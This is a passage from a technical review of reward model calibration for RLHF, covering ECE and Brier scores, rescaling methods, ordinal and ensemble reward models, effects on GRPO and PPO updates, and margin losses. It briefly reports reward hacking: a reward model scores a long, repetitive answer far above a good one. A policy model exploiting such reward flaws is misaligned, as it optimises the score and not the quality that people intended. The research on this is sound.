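| 0.4 | 50 | 59.9% | 30 (60.0%) | 69.0% |
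| 1 | 30 | 73.1% | 22 (73.3%) | 88.1% |
| 2 | 20 | 88.1% | 18 (90.0%) | 98.2% |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.019, or about 0.005. Doubling every score raises it to 0.106, because the model's predictions become far more confident than people's choices justify. Accuracy stays at 70%, since the same response still scores higher in every pair.

A reward model can also be calibrated even if it cannot tell a good response from a bad one. If it gives every response the same score, it predicts that each response in a pair has a 50% chance of winning. When each pair is counted in both orders, the first response wins half the time, so the ECE is exactly 0.

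The Brier score catches both problems. It is 0.197 for the original model, 0.209 after doubling and 0.250 for the model that always predicts 50%. With pairs counted in both orders and identical predictions within each bin, it splits into

Brier = 0.25 − Σ w_m (freq − 0.5)² + Σ w_m (freq − conf)²

where w_m is the share of predictions in bin m. The first sum measures how well the model separates clear cases from close ones. It is 0.053 for the original model, with or without doubling, and 0 for the constant one. The second sum measures miscalibration, and doubling raises it from almost nothing to 0.012. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood to check conclusions based on ECE. For a reward model, the negative log-likelihood is simply the Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs.

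ECE is misleading if the chosen response is always listed first. Suppose a model gives one response in each of ten pairs a 70% chance of being preferred, and people prefer that response in seven of them. The model is perfectly calibrated. But with the chosen response always first, it predicts 0.7 for seven pairs and 0.3 for the other three, while the observed frequency is 100% in both bins. The ECE is then 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and a more overconfident model could get a lower one. Adding each pair again in reverse order, with the opposite label, fixes this. The first response then wins seven of the ten comparisons in the 0.7 bin and three of the ten in the 0.3 bin, so the ECE is 0.

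*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models from ETH Zurich, doubles its test set in this way. The dataset in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) always lists the preferred item second, so the paper's reliability diagrams cover only half the probability range. The Brier score doesn't have this problem because it is the same for a pair in either order.

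Even a correctly computed ECE can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model predicts 70% for equal numbers of coding and creative-writing pairs. If the true rates are 80% for coding and 60% for creative writing, the bin averages 70% and looks perfectly calibrated. ECE also depends on the number of bins and where their edges fall.

### Pairs, single responses and other meanings of the word

A reward model can be calibrated on pairs without its individual scores having a fixed meaning. Pointwise calibration requires a score to match the quality of a response without comparing it to another. *SWE-RM* (2025), which describes a reward model for software engineering agents, defines it for scores between 0 and 1: of all attempts with score α, a fraction α should be good.

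A reward model can be calibrated on pairs of responses but not on individual responses, or the reverse. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a coding prompt preserves pairwise calibration, but gives coding answers higher scores than equally good answers to other prompts. Conversely, a model could score both responses to a prompt 0.7, and be right that 70% of such responses are good, but the scores wouldn't show which response people prefer.

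*Llama 2* (2023) compared reward scores for individual responses with human ratings. Three annotators rated each response on a seven-point scale, and the average reward score rose with the rating for both helpfulness and safety. The paper concluded that its reward models were well calibrated and could be used as a pointwise metric despite their pairwise training. This result on Meta's prompts is useful for tracking progress between training runs, but it is weaker than calibration in the probabilistic sense, because a rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular predicted frequency.

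Choosing the best of several responses raises a further question. Bradley–Terry scores extend to larger sets through the Plackett–Luce model, which gives response i a probability of being the best of

e^(r_i) / Σ e^(r_j)

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, showed that calibration on pairs does not guarantee calibration on these top-choice probabilities. In a variant of one of their examples, a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them C, B, A, and a twelfth choose each of the four remaining orders. Every pair splits 50–50, so a reward model that scores all three equally is perfectly calibrated on pairs. But it gives each response a one-in-three chance of being the favourite, while only one person in six ranks B first.

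Some papers use "calibration" to mean something else. *CHARM* (2025) uses it for correcting a reward model's bias towards the outputs of particular language models. The method brings the reward model's implied win rates closer to those from Chatbot Arena, and is meant to change which response wins. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) uses the term for the rank correlation between model scores and human ratings. For one 8-billion-parameter reward model, the correlation fell from 0.40 on all pairs to 0.17 on the 65% of pairs where annotators disagreed most. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether the predicted probabilities were right.

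### Calibration inside and outside the training distribution

Bai and colleagues published calibration curves for the reward models behind Anthropic's early assistant. They set aside 35% of their comparisons for this test and plotted accuracy against the score gap Δ. For reward models trained only on helpfulness data, accuracy followed σ(Δ) very closely. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

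A calibrated score gap Δ can be converted into Elo points. On the Elo scale, a player who leads by D points has a predicted win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). Setting this equal to σ(Δ) gives D = (400 / ln 10) · Δ, or about 174 Elo points for each unit of score. Bai and colleagues used this conversion to compare reward model scores with crowdworkers' preferences between models.

Bai and colleagues claimed calibration only for text like the training data, and one of their tests supports that limit. On a separate set of comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model was confidently wrong about three pairs. In each, the better response was an admission of not knowing the answer, while the worse one was detailed, well written and misleading. In the worst case, which was about how US presidential elections work, people had written both responses, whereas the reward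 model had been trained only on text from language models. Bai and colleagues also found significant failures once reinforcement learning pushed scores well above the range they had checked.

Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of the Bradley–Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Unlike in the 2017 work on classifiers, better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. The relationship was imperfect and varied by subject. It was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in the last two because a tiny slip can make a response completely wrong.

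The ECE values should be read with caution. The formula in the paper's appendix divides each raw score by the sum of the scores without first taking exponentials. Bradley–Terry scores can be negative, so the formula may not give valid probabilities. The benchmark also records which answer is verified as correct, not how many people prefer it, so a reward model that accurately predicts divided human opinion could look underconfident.

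### Rescaling the scores after training

The simplest repair is temperature scaling. It divides every score by one number T, so that the predicted probability becomes σ(Δ/T):

1. Set aside preference pairs that the reward model has not trained on.
2. Compute the score gap for each pair.
3. Find the T that gives the lowest average −log σ(Δ/T).
4. Divide all later scores by that T.

A T above 1 shrinks the gaps, which is what *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) says neural networks usually need, because they are commonly overconfident. In the doubled example above, the best T would be close to 2. With a single number to fit, the method needs little data. It can't correct a model that is overconfident on one kind of prompt and underconfident on another. Nor can it change the ranking of any responses, so accuracy and best-of-N selection stay the same.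 (It does change the balance between the reward and a KL penalty.)

Platt scaling adds an offset. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it for single responses: using examples with known quality labels, fit a and b so that

P(response is good) = σ(a·r + b)

The offset supplies the zero point that Bradley–Terry training leaves undefined. As long as a is positive, the ranking doesn't change.

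Platt scaling gives inconsistent probabilities when it is applied to score gaps with a nonzero offset b. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and a gap of 1, the first response has a σ(1.5) = 82% probability of being preferred. If the order is reversed, the gap becomes −1 and the other response has a probability of σ(−0.5) = 38%, so the two add up to 120%. They add up to 100% for every pair only if b is zero, which makes Platt scaling the same as temperature scaling with T = 1/a.

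More flexible calibration methods are more likely to change the ranking. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes isotonic regression for process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it can tie two different scores but can't reverse their order. Histogram binning, one of the baselines in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), replaces each prediction with the success rate observed in its bin, which can reverse the order. If responses scored between 0.6 and 0.7 happened to succeed 72% of the time in the calibration data, and those scored between 0.7 and 0.8 only 68%, the method would rank the first group above the second.

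All of these corrections depend on the data used to fit them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* points out that the same score can mean different things for a coding question and a creative-writing prompt, and that a correction becomes outdated as reinforcement learning shifts the distribution of scores.

### Ordinal scores

Another approach is to train the reward model to predict a position on a scale. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, did this with 186,000 responses from real conversations with chatbots. A language model classified each user's reaction on a scale from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). The reward model learned the probabilities that the rating y would exceed 1, 2 and 3, and its score is the expected rating:

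r = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 give a score of 2.8. This training objective differs from the Bradley–Terry loss, so it can change how the reward model ranks responses.

On the normal-difficulty part of the benchmark RM-Bench, WildReward had an ECE of 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on preference pairs. Peng and colleagues measured WildReward's ECE after fitting Platt scaling on half of the benchmark and testing on the other half. The result therefore shows that the gaps can be converted into good probabilities for similar data, but σ(Δ) probably wasn't accurate before scaling. About half of the pairs had gaps above 0.2, and WildReward was right on 87% of those, while σ(0.2) is only 55%. The offset in the fit also makes a low ECE easier to get, because even a model with uninformative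 gaps could score well if every pair were given a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether scores are comparable across prompts, using 948 held-out responses that users had received well or badly. WildReward was better than conventional reward models at scoring the well-received responses above the badly received ones. It had an advantage, though, because the test responses came from the same collection of conversations as its training data and were labeled by largely the same procedure.

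The ordinal probabilistic reward model, from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), keeps the whole distribution over ratings. It has no scalar head. The language model reads a prompt and a response, and the probabilities it gives to the digits 1 to 9 as the next token, rescaled to add up to 1, become the distribution. The probability that response A beats response B is then

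P(A beats B) = Σ P(A is rated i) · P(B is rated below i)

Training raises this probability for the chosen response. An optional extra stage pushes ratings towards 1–3 for responses labelled "bad", 4–6 for "normal" and 7–9 for "good".

The ranking can depend on how a team uses the distribution. Suppose A is certain to be rated 7, while B has a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 3. B beats A 60% of the time, but A has the higher average rating, 7 to 6. The researchers use the average. Taking the most likely digit instead produced many ties and lowered benchmark results by 8.7% to 17.5%.

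On RewardBench, ECE fell from 26.7% for the baseline to 10.6% for the ordinal model and 5.2% after the extra training stage with quality labels. The baseline was Qwen-2.5-32B with no reward training, so the comparison doesn't show that ordinal models are better calibrated than Bradley–Terry ones. The test grouped the ratings into the three quality levels and compared them with labels checked by GPT-4o and people, so it measures pointwise calibration on the same levels that the extra stage trains. That stage lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's main RewardBench result from 91.3% to 88.9%.

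### Ensembles and uncertainty heads

A prediction of 50% can mean that people are evenly divided or that the reward model was trained on too little similar data to predict their preference. Calibration doesn't distinguish between these cases, but an ensemble can. An ensemble is a set of reward models, or of heads on one network, trained on the same data in slightly different ways. If every member gives a reward gap near 0, people are probably divided. If half give 2 and half give −2, the disagreement suggests that the training data had too few similar examples.

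*RewardUQ* compares four reward model designs that each give a response a score r and an uncertainty u. The first puts 20 small heads on a frozen language model. The second trains eight lightweight sets of adapter weights throughout the network. The third scores the response 20 times with a DPO-trained model, switching off random parts of the model each time. For these three, r and u are the mean and standard deviation of the individual scores. The fourth uses a single linear head and estimates mathematically how uncertain its weights are. The range for a response is r ± k·u, where the researchers set k.

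For example, suppose k is 2, A scores 1.0 with uncertainty 0.2, and B scores 0.2 with uncertainty 0.3. A's range is then 0.6 to 1.4 and B's is −0.4 to 0.8. The central estimate of A's chance of winning is σ(0.8) = 69%, and the plausible values run from σ(0.6 − 0.8) = 45% to σ(1.4 + 0.4) = 86%. Researchers count such bounds as calibrated when the true frequency stays within them. This is a weaker requirement than calibration of the central estimate, because very wide bounds always meet it.

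The missing zero point is a problem here too. If one head scores two responses at 10 and 9 and another scores them at 0 and −1, both heads give the same gap, yet the standard deviation of each response's scores is about 7. The researchers therefore add a training penalty that keeps scores centred on zero.

Ensembles can change the ranking, because the average of several heads can order two responses differently than a single head would. Ranking by a lower bound, the score minus k times the uncertainty, can change it again. With k = 2, a response scoring 1.0 with uncertainty 0.4 has a lower bound of 0.2, and one scoring 0.8 with uncertainty 0.1 has a lower bound of 0.6, so the second response ranks higher despite its lower score.

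After training on public preference data, all four designs generally had an ECE below 0.1 on RewardBench, and none was consistently best. The researchers had chosen training settings partly for good calibration on a different dataset, so ordinary reward models may be less well calibrated. Small models gave many predictions near 50% and were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from 50%. The starting model mattered more than the design. Methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. The researchers did not train any policies with these reward models.

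## Does calibration improve the trained policy?

The main argument for calibration is that a policy-gradient update weights each response by its score, so the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. If a reward model is overconfident about some responses, those responses have too much influence on the policy. This is plausible, but experiments have not settled it. Thies and colleagues found that better-calibrated reward models also tend to be more accurate, so two reward models being compared usually differ in both properties.

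### How miscalibration enters the policy gradient

*SWE-RM* makes the argument precise for coding agents. Its reward model gives each attempt at a software task a score r between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the attempt succeeds. In the simplest policy-gradient method, an attempt contributes

r · ∇log π

to the update, where π is the probability that the policy gives to the attempt. The ideal contribution is c · ∇log π, where c is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Let b(r) be the true success rate of attempts with score r, minus r. Then

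r · ∇log π = P(success | r) · ∇log π − b(r) · ∇log π

The first part is what a calibrated score would contribute, and the rest is the miscalibration term. If attempts scored 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, b is −0.3 and each counts for 50% more than it should.

The paper concludes that a perfectly calibrated reward model gives the ideal update on average, but this doesn't follow. Suppose the policy succeeds on half of its attempts and the reward model scores every attempt 0.5. The scores are perfectly calibrated, yet the policy learns nothing, because pushing every attempt up equally leaves the probabilities where they were. The full difference between the ideal update and the actual one is

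E[ (c − P(success | r)) · ∇log π ] + E[ b(r) · ∇log π ]

Calibration removes only the second term. The first arises when successful and failed attempts get the same score, and only a reward model that distinguishes them can reduce it. The paper's claim that miscalibration always adds variance to the gradient is false, since a reward model that scores everything 0 produces a gradient with no variance.

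One experiment compared two reward models that were about equally good at picking the best of several attempts, with improvements of 4.7% and 4.5%. When used for reinforcement learning, one produced a policy that improved smoothly, while the run with the other collapsed. The successful run's reward model had about a third of the other model's expected calibration error (ECE).

It was also better at telling successes from failures. Its AUC, the chance that a random successful attempt outscores a random failed one, was 0.095 higher. Both reward models trained on 20,000 attempts, but the better one's attempts came from several policies and sources, with two successes for every failure. The other's came from one source and from a different model than the policy, with one success for every four failures. Any of these differences could have caused the collapse.

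Another run has the same problem. Policies trained with a "poorly calibrated" reward model scored 15.0 on Terminal Bench, a test of command-line tasks, compared with 31.3 for policies trained with SWE-RM's scores alone. But the poorly calibrated model was trained on 5,000 attempts and SWE-RM on about 100,000.

The paper contains a nearly ideal pair of reward models for isolating calibration. One was trained with equal numbers of successes and failures, the other with one success for every eight failures. On one agent's attempts, they had almost the same AUC (0.782 and 0.778) but very different ECEs (0.132 and 0.349). Picking the best of 32 attempts solved 60.8% of the tasks with the first model and 60.2% with the second, which fits the expectation that calibration doesn't affect best-of-N. The paper reports no reinforcement learning runs with this pair.

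### Which kinds of miscalibration reach the policy

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, and GRPO standardises the scores within each prompt, so some kinds of miscalibration never affect the policy. Suppose four responses to one prompt, A to D, have calibrated scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The table compares these with three sets of miscalibrated scores.

| Scores of A, B, C, D | Predicted chance that D beats B | GRPO advantages |
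|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 (calibrated) | 88% | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0, 2, 4, 6 (every gap doubled) | 98% | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0, 1, 2, 2.1 (D scored too low) | 75% | −1.50, −0.32, 0.85, 0.97 |
| 0, 5, 2, 3 (B scored too high) | 12% | −1.39, 1.39, −0.28, 0.28 |

Doubling every gap between scores makes the reward model badly overconfident, but GRPO cancels the doubling completely. Scoring D too low leaves the order intact, so accuracy doesn't change, but D loses most of its lead over C in the update. Scoring B too high makes training encourage B most, even though the policy should produce it less often.

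Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a similar case in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. A prompt asked for a brief, practical tip. The reward model scored a good answer 8 and a long, repetitive one 20. The 20 raised the group's average to 9, so the good answer's advantage was −0.15 and the repetitive one's was +1.66. In their method, the reward model predicts a range for each score, and responses with wide ranges get less weight. They report less reward hacking and better alignment than with standard GRPO, but the method changes the policy update as well as the reward model, so the results don't show that calibrated scores alone improve the policy.

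With PPO, doubling every score has the same effect as halving the KL coefficient β, so a team that tunes β for its reward model corrects uniform overconfidence without measuring it. A single β can't correct a reward model that doubles the score gaps between responses on coding prompts but not on creative writing prompts. GRPO can correct this difference because it standardises the scores for each prompt separately.

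| Error in the raw scores | Best-of-N | GRPO | PPO with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gaps too wide by the same factor | No effect | No effect | Same as lowering β |
| Gaps too wide on some kinds of prompt | No effect | No effect | Policy moves too far on those prompts |
| Gaps within a prompt distorted, order intact | No effect | Changes the advantages | Changes the policy |
| Order within a prompt changed | Can change the choice | Changes the advantages | Changes the policy |

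The same reasoning applies when a team adds a margin to the training loss to widen the gaps. GRPO removes the effect only if the margin scales every gap by the same factor.

These rules hold for raw scores, but not for scores already converted into probabilities, as in SWE-RM. Applying σ to the calibrated scores in the example gives rewards of 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, and B's advantage is −0.20. Doubling the scores first gives 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 and 1.00, and B's advantage becomes +0.20. The overconfidence scales every raw score by the same factor, but σ is nonlinear, so it changes the relative gaps between the rewards, and standardisation can't undo that.

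An experiment on program speed illustrates how little a uniform correction can matter. The researchers behind *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) trained 16 language models with rewards based on measured run times, and varied the linear correction that they applied to those times. The choice of correction during training made almost no difference to the results. (This is calibration of a measuring instrument, not of probabilities.)

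Cancellation also means that shrinking a bad reward doesn't make it harmless. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents received a small extra reward at each step. When every attempt in a group failed, this extra reward could be the main difference between them, and GRPO scaled it up to full-sized advantages. Across a tenfold range of weights on the extra reward, the largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9, and training collapsed every time.

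The harm from a reward model's errors also depends on which responses they affect. Shang and colleagues showed that errors on responses the policy almost never produces do little harm. But ECE weights errors by how often they occur in the test set, whose responses may be very different from the policy's. This may be one reason Wen and colleagues found almost no correlation between ECE and policy results.

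### A calibrated judge against an ordinary one

The most informative direct test so far is in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026). They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to solve mathematics problems, using a 26-billion-parameter judge as the reward. Given a problem and an answer, a special output layer on the judge gives the probability that the answer is correct. They asked the question with the two options in both orders, averaged the results and applied Platt scaling, which they fitted once on 1,024 labelled answers from other models and then left unchanged.

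The experiments used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that preserves the scale of the rewards, so calibration had a better chance of affecting the policy than it would under standard GRPO. Each run lasted 100 steps, and only the reward differed. Evaluation used MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | MATH500 accuracy | Gain over the untrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | – |
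| Random | 72.8% | +0.65 |
| Ordinary softmax judge | 75.5% | +3.35 |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | +4.65 |
| Check against the correct answer | 76.9% | +4.75 |

The calibrated judge raised accuracy by 4.65 points and did about as well as checking against the correct answers, which the judge had no access to. The random reward shows that reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the gain. This control is necessary because other researchers have found that some Qwen models improve even with random rewards.

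The softmax judge is the more important control for calibration. It uses the same underlying language model, prompt and corrections, but takes its probability from the model's ordinary next-token predictions. Training with it gave a gain of 3.35 points, compared with 4.65 for the better-calibrated judge, even though its calibration error on the policy's own answers was nearly twice as high (0.141 against 0.074). Most of the gain therefore didn't require the better calibration. The 1.30-point difference between the judges has a 95% interval from −0.50 to +3.10, so the experiment doesn't show which one trains the better policy. Each reward also had only one training run, and two evaluations of the same checkpoint differed by almost a point.

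Even a clear win over the softmax judge would not have shown that calibration was the cause. The calibrated judge also ranked answers better, with an AUC of 0.956 against 0.943, and both judges were Platt-scaled with the same labels. A cleaner test would train two policies with the same judge, one on its probabilities before Platt scaling and the other on its probabilities after. The judge would then rank answers identically for both policies, and only the sizes of the rewards would differ.

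A better reward also had little room to help. In 57% of the groups, the policy's eight answers were all correct or all incorrect, so neither judge had a correct answer to separate from an incorrect one.

Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore ran a separate test on 1,758 problems that the untrained policy mostly failed. The judge was overconfident on these problems, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% were correct. The reward also included partial credit for the steps before the first error. The policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% when trained on the correct answers, although this difference too could be due to chance.

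The narrow gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers is a likelier cause of the shortfall than the overconfidence they blame. Dr. GRPO subtracts each group's average reward, so overestimating every answer to a problem by the same amount has no effect. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, while the exact check gives 1 and 0. Recalibrating on hard problems might widen that gap, but they have not tried it.

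### Turning scores into ranks

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, use "calibrated reward" for something different: a response's rank among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. Their aim is to train a policy for the way people will use it, for example by sampling four responses and keeping the best. The method works as follows:

1. Sample 100 responses to each training prompt from the reference policy and score them.
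2. Give each new response the share of those 100 that it outscores, counting a tie as half. A response that outscores 90 and ties with two gets 0.91.
3. Apply a function that suits the intended use.
4. Train the policy with PPO on the result.

Ranks depend only on the order of the scores, so the accuracy of σ(Δ) makes no difference if the order stays the same. Ranks also discard a calibrated reward model's information about how much responses differ in quality. If all 100 responses are almost equally good, their ranks still spread from 0 to 1. The paper calls reward models miscalibrated when their scores don't rise linearly with rank, but a reward model with perfectly accurate preference probabilities could fail that test.

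For best-of-4, the function is e^(10u), where u is the rank. A response that outscores 90% of the reference responses gets about 55 times the reward of the median response, so training concentrates on the best responses. For safety, Balashankar and colleagues consider an attacker who samples repeatedly and keeps the worst response. They use −e^(−10u), which penalises the lowest ranks most.

The outcome measure was the win rate against the reference policy at a given KL divergence. A larger reward model acted as judge and agreed with human preference labels about 77% of the time. Using the rank alone improved the ordinary win rate on helpfulness and harmlessness, and matched the best existing methods on summarisation. With the exponential functions, win rates were higher than the strongest alternative by up to 3% for best-of-4 on helpfulness, 8% for best-of-4 on summarisation, and 5% for worst-of-4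 on harmlessness.

These comparisons of trained policies support putting rewards on a common scale for each prompt, but not making preference probabilities accurate. GRPO also compares each response with others to the same prompt, and in a matched test its ordinary win rate was similar to InfAlign's. InfAlign did better on best-of-4, which its function was designed for.

The paper also reports that calibration protects against misleading cues. The researchers added stock phrases such as "Sure" to the preferred responses in the training data, then to the worse responses in the test data. The calibrated reward models stayed more accurate. The ranking step never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt, so the difference must come from another part of how the researchers built the calibrated models.

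### Rewarding accurate statements of confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, aim to calibrate the policy itself. They ask a language model to answer a question and state its confidence from 0 to 10. Policies trained with RLHF mostly gave high numbers, whether or not their answers were right. To find the cause, they took identical responses and added a high confidence score to one copy and a low one to the other. Reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the high-confidence copy, even when the response was bad.

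One of their remedies, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model on responses with added confidence scores. The loss for each preference pair is

−log σ( r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low) ) − log σ( r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high) )

The reward model learns to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

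new reward = r + 2 · (r − m) · (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score without the confidence statement, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose m is 1. A response with a score of 3 gets an adjusted score of 4.6 if its stated confidence is 0.9, but only 1.8 if it is 0.2. For a response with a score of 0, the same confidence levels give −0.8 and +0.6, so stating low confidence raises the score of a poor answer.

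The main outcome was the ECE of the policy's stated confidence on six datasets. On grade-school mathematics problems with written reasoning, PPO-M lowered the ECE of a Llama 3 policy by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points, to 77.0%, compared with a policy trained on the same prompts with the original reward model. The effects on general ability were small and mixed. On MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, the Llama policy scored 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C, against 8.00 with ordinary PPO. On Arena-Hard, it scored 14.1 with PPO-M and 13.7 with PPO-C, against 14.6 with ordinary PPO.

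A policy's ECE can fall without the policy getting better at recognising its mistakes. On common-sense questions without written reasoning, PPO-C cut the Llama policy's ECE from 0.173 to 0.046, mostly by lowering its confidence to match its average accuracy. The chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than an incorrect one rose only from 58.2% to 58.4%, where 50% is guessing. On mathematics without written reasoning, where only about one answer in ten was correct, the ECE remained above 0.8 with either method.

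An accurate reward model would not be enough to keep a policy's confidence calibrated either. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes confident wrong answers as a known result of training with GRPO and similar algorithms, even when rewards are based on the outcome of each answer.

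## Margin losses and what each form does to the scores

The training loss largely determines how wide a reward model's score gaps become. Many teams add a margin to the Bradley–Terry loss, a number meant to widen the gap on some or all pairs. Its effect depends on where it appears in the formula, which varies between teams. Some margins widen the gaps permanently, while others only change how much weight each pair gets in training.

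Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat reward modelling as ordinary two-way classification, where the loss can be any suitable function f of the score gap Δ. The gradient for one pair is then

∇loss = f′(Δ) · [ ∇r(x, chosen) − ∇r(x, rejected) ]

so two such losses differ only in the slope f′(Δ). Call −f′(Δ) the push, because it measures how strongly a training step widens the gap. For the Bradley–Terry loss it is 1 − σ(Δ).

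To find the gap at which training would ideally settle, suppose that a fraction p of people prefer response A to response B, and let Δ be A's score minus B's. The expected loss is

p · f(Δ) + (1 − p) · f(−Δ)

and for a smooth loss it is lowest where p · f′(Δ) = (1 − p) · f′(−Δ). For the Bradley–Terry loss this gives Δ = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.10 when p is 0.75. The results below assume that the margin is the same whichever response wins.

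### An offset inside the sigmoid

The most common margin loss subtracts m from the gap:

loss = −log σ(Δ − m), push = 1 − σ(Δ − m)

With m = 1, a pair with a gap of 1 still gets a push of 0.50, compared with 0.27 under the plain loss. To find the best gap, set the two sides equal:

p / (1 + e^(Δ − m)) = (1 − p) / (1 + e^(−Δ − m))

This is a quadratic equation in e^Δ, with the solution

e^Δ = [ (2p − 1) + √( (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)e^(−2m) ) ] / [ 2(1 − p)e^(−m) ]

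For p = 0.75 and m = 1, e^Δ is 5.94, so the gap Δ is 1.78. The usual reading of this gap is that 86% of people prefer A, but only 75% do. With m = 3, the gap is 3.69 and the predicted share is 98%.

The offset m enlarges gaps most, in relative terms, when people are almost evenly divided. Near an even split, it multiplies the gap without an offset by about (1 + e^m)/2, which is 1.9 for m = 1 and 10.5 for m = 3. With m = 3, a 51% majority produces a gap of 0.41, which would normally mean a 60% majority. When people nearly all agree, the offset adds about m to the gap. If they are evenly divided, the best gap is 0 for any m.

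The Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to adding random noise to both scores and preferring the response with the higher noisy score. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, show that σ(Δ − m) is then the probability that A's noisy score is higher by more than m. This explains the overstatement, because the margin loss maximizes that probability even though the label records only that somebody preferred A, perhaps narrowly.

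At the calibrated gap of 1.10, with m = 1, A's noisy score beats B's by more than 1 in 52% of cases, and B's beats A's by more than 1 in 11%. In the other 37%, the two scores are within 1 of each other. The offset loss treats every label as a win by more than 1, ignoring these close calls. Widening the gap makes close calls less probable, so training pushes the gap past its calibrated value.

### A weight on the loss

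A number placed in front of the logarithm has a different effect:

loss = −w · log σ(Δ), push = w · (1 − σ(Δ))

Some researchers also use "margin" to mean a weight that multiplies the loss. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes the open reward model INF-ORM as using a "margin" of 10, 3 or 1 in this way. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) calls the same form scaled Bradley–Terry and uses weights of 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A weight of 3 is equivalent to including the pair three times in the dataset.

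The weight multiplies both sides of the equation for the best gap, so it cancels. A 75% majority still gives a gap of 1.10, and σ(Δ) is still the right probability.

The table compares the push from an offset of 3 with the push from a weight of 3 when the model ranks a pair badly wrong, slightly right or clearly right.

| Current gap | Plain loss | Offset, m = 3 | Weight, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
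| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The offset barely changes the gradient with respect to the score gap on a badly misranked pair, because that gradient is already near its maximum of 1. It mainly keeps widening the score gap on pairs the model already ranks correctly. The weight triples the gradient on every pair, which has the largest effect on badly misranked ones.

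Wang and colleagues similarly compare the losses. At a gap of 1, the offset loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94, and they suggest that such a high loss on a correct prediction could drive the model away from it. The gradients don't support this for a single pair, since they are nearly equal in size (0.88 and 0.81) and both widen the gap in the right direction. Wang and colleagues also argue that annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences, which is a better reason for weighting. If 30% of "slightly better" labels and 5% of "much better" labels are wrong, and the two kinds are equally common, wrong labels carry 17.5% of the total weight under the plain loss but 11.3% with weights of 1 and 3.

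The weight cancels only if it is the same for both outcomes. Suppose the 75% who prefer A all call it much better (weight 3), while the 25% who prefer B call it slightly better (weight 1). The best gap is then ln(0.75 × 3 / 0.25) = 2.20, which predicts a 90% preference for A. The scores now reflect both how many people prefer each response and how strongly they prefer it. That may be useful, but σ(Δ) is no longer the share of people who prefer A.

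A weight that depends on the model's own prediction doesn't cancel either. Focal loss, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, define alongside several other alternatives, multiplies the Bradley–Terry loss by (1 − σ(Δ))^γ to concentrate training on hard pairs. Its push is

(1 − s)^γ · [ 1 − s − γ · s · ln s ], where s = σ(Δ)

With γ = 2, a 75% majority gives a gap of only 0.41, which predicts 60%.

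A margin subtracted outside the sigmoid has no effect on training, because it is a constant with no gradient. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) prints the loss this way, with the margin subtracted from log σ(Δ). The stated aim is wider gaps for stronger preferences, so the margin presumably belongs inside the sigmoid.

### Hinge and squared error

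Hinge loss drops the sigmoid altogether:

loss = max(0, m − Δ)

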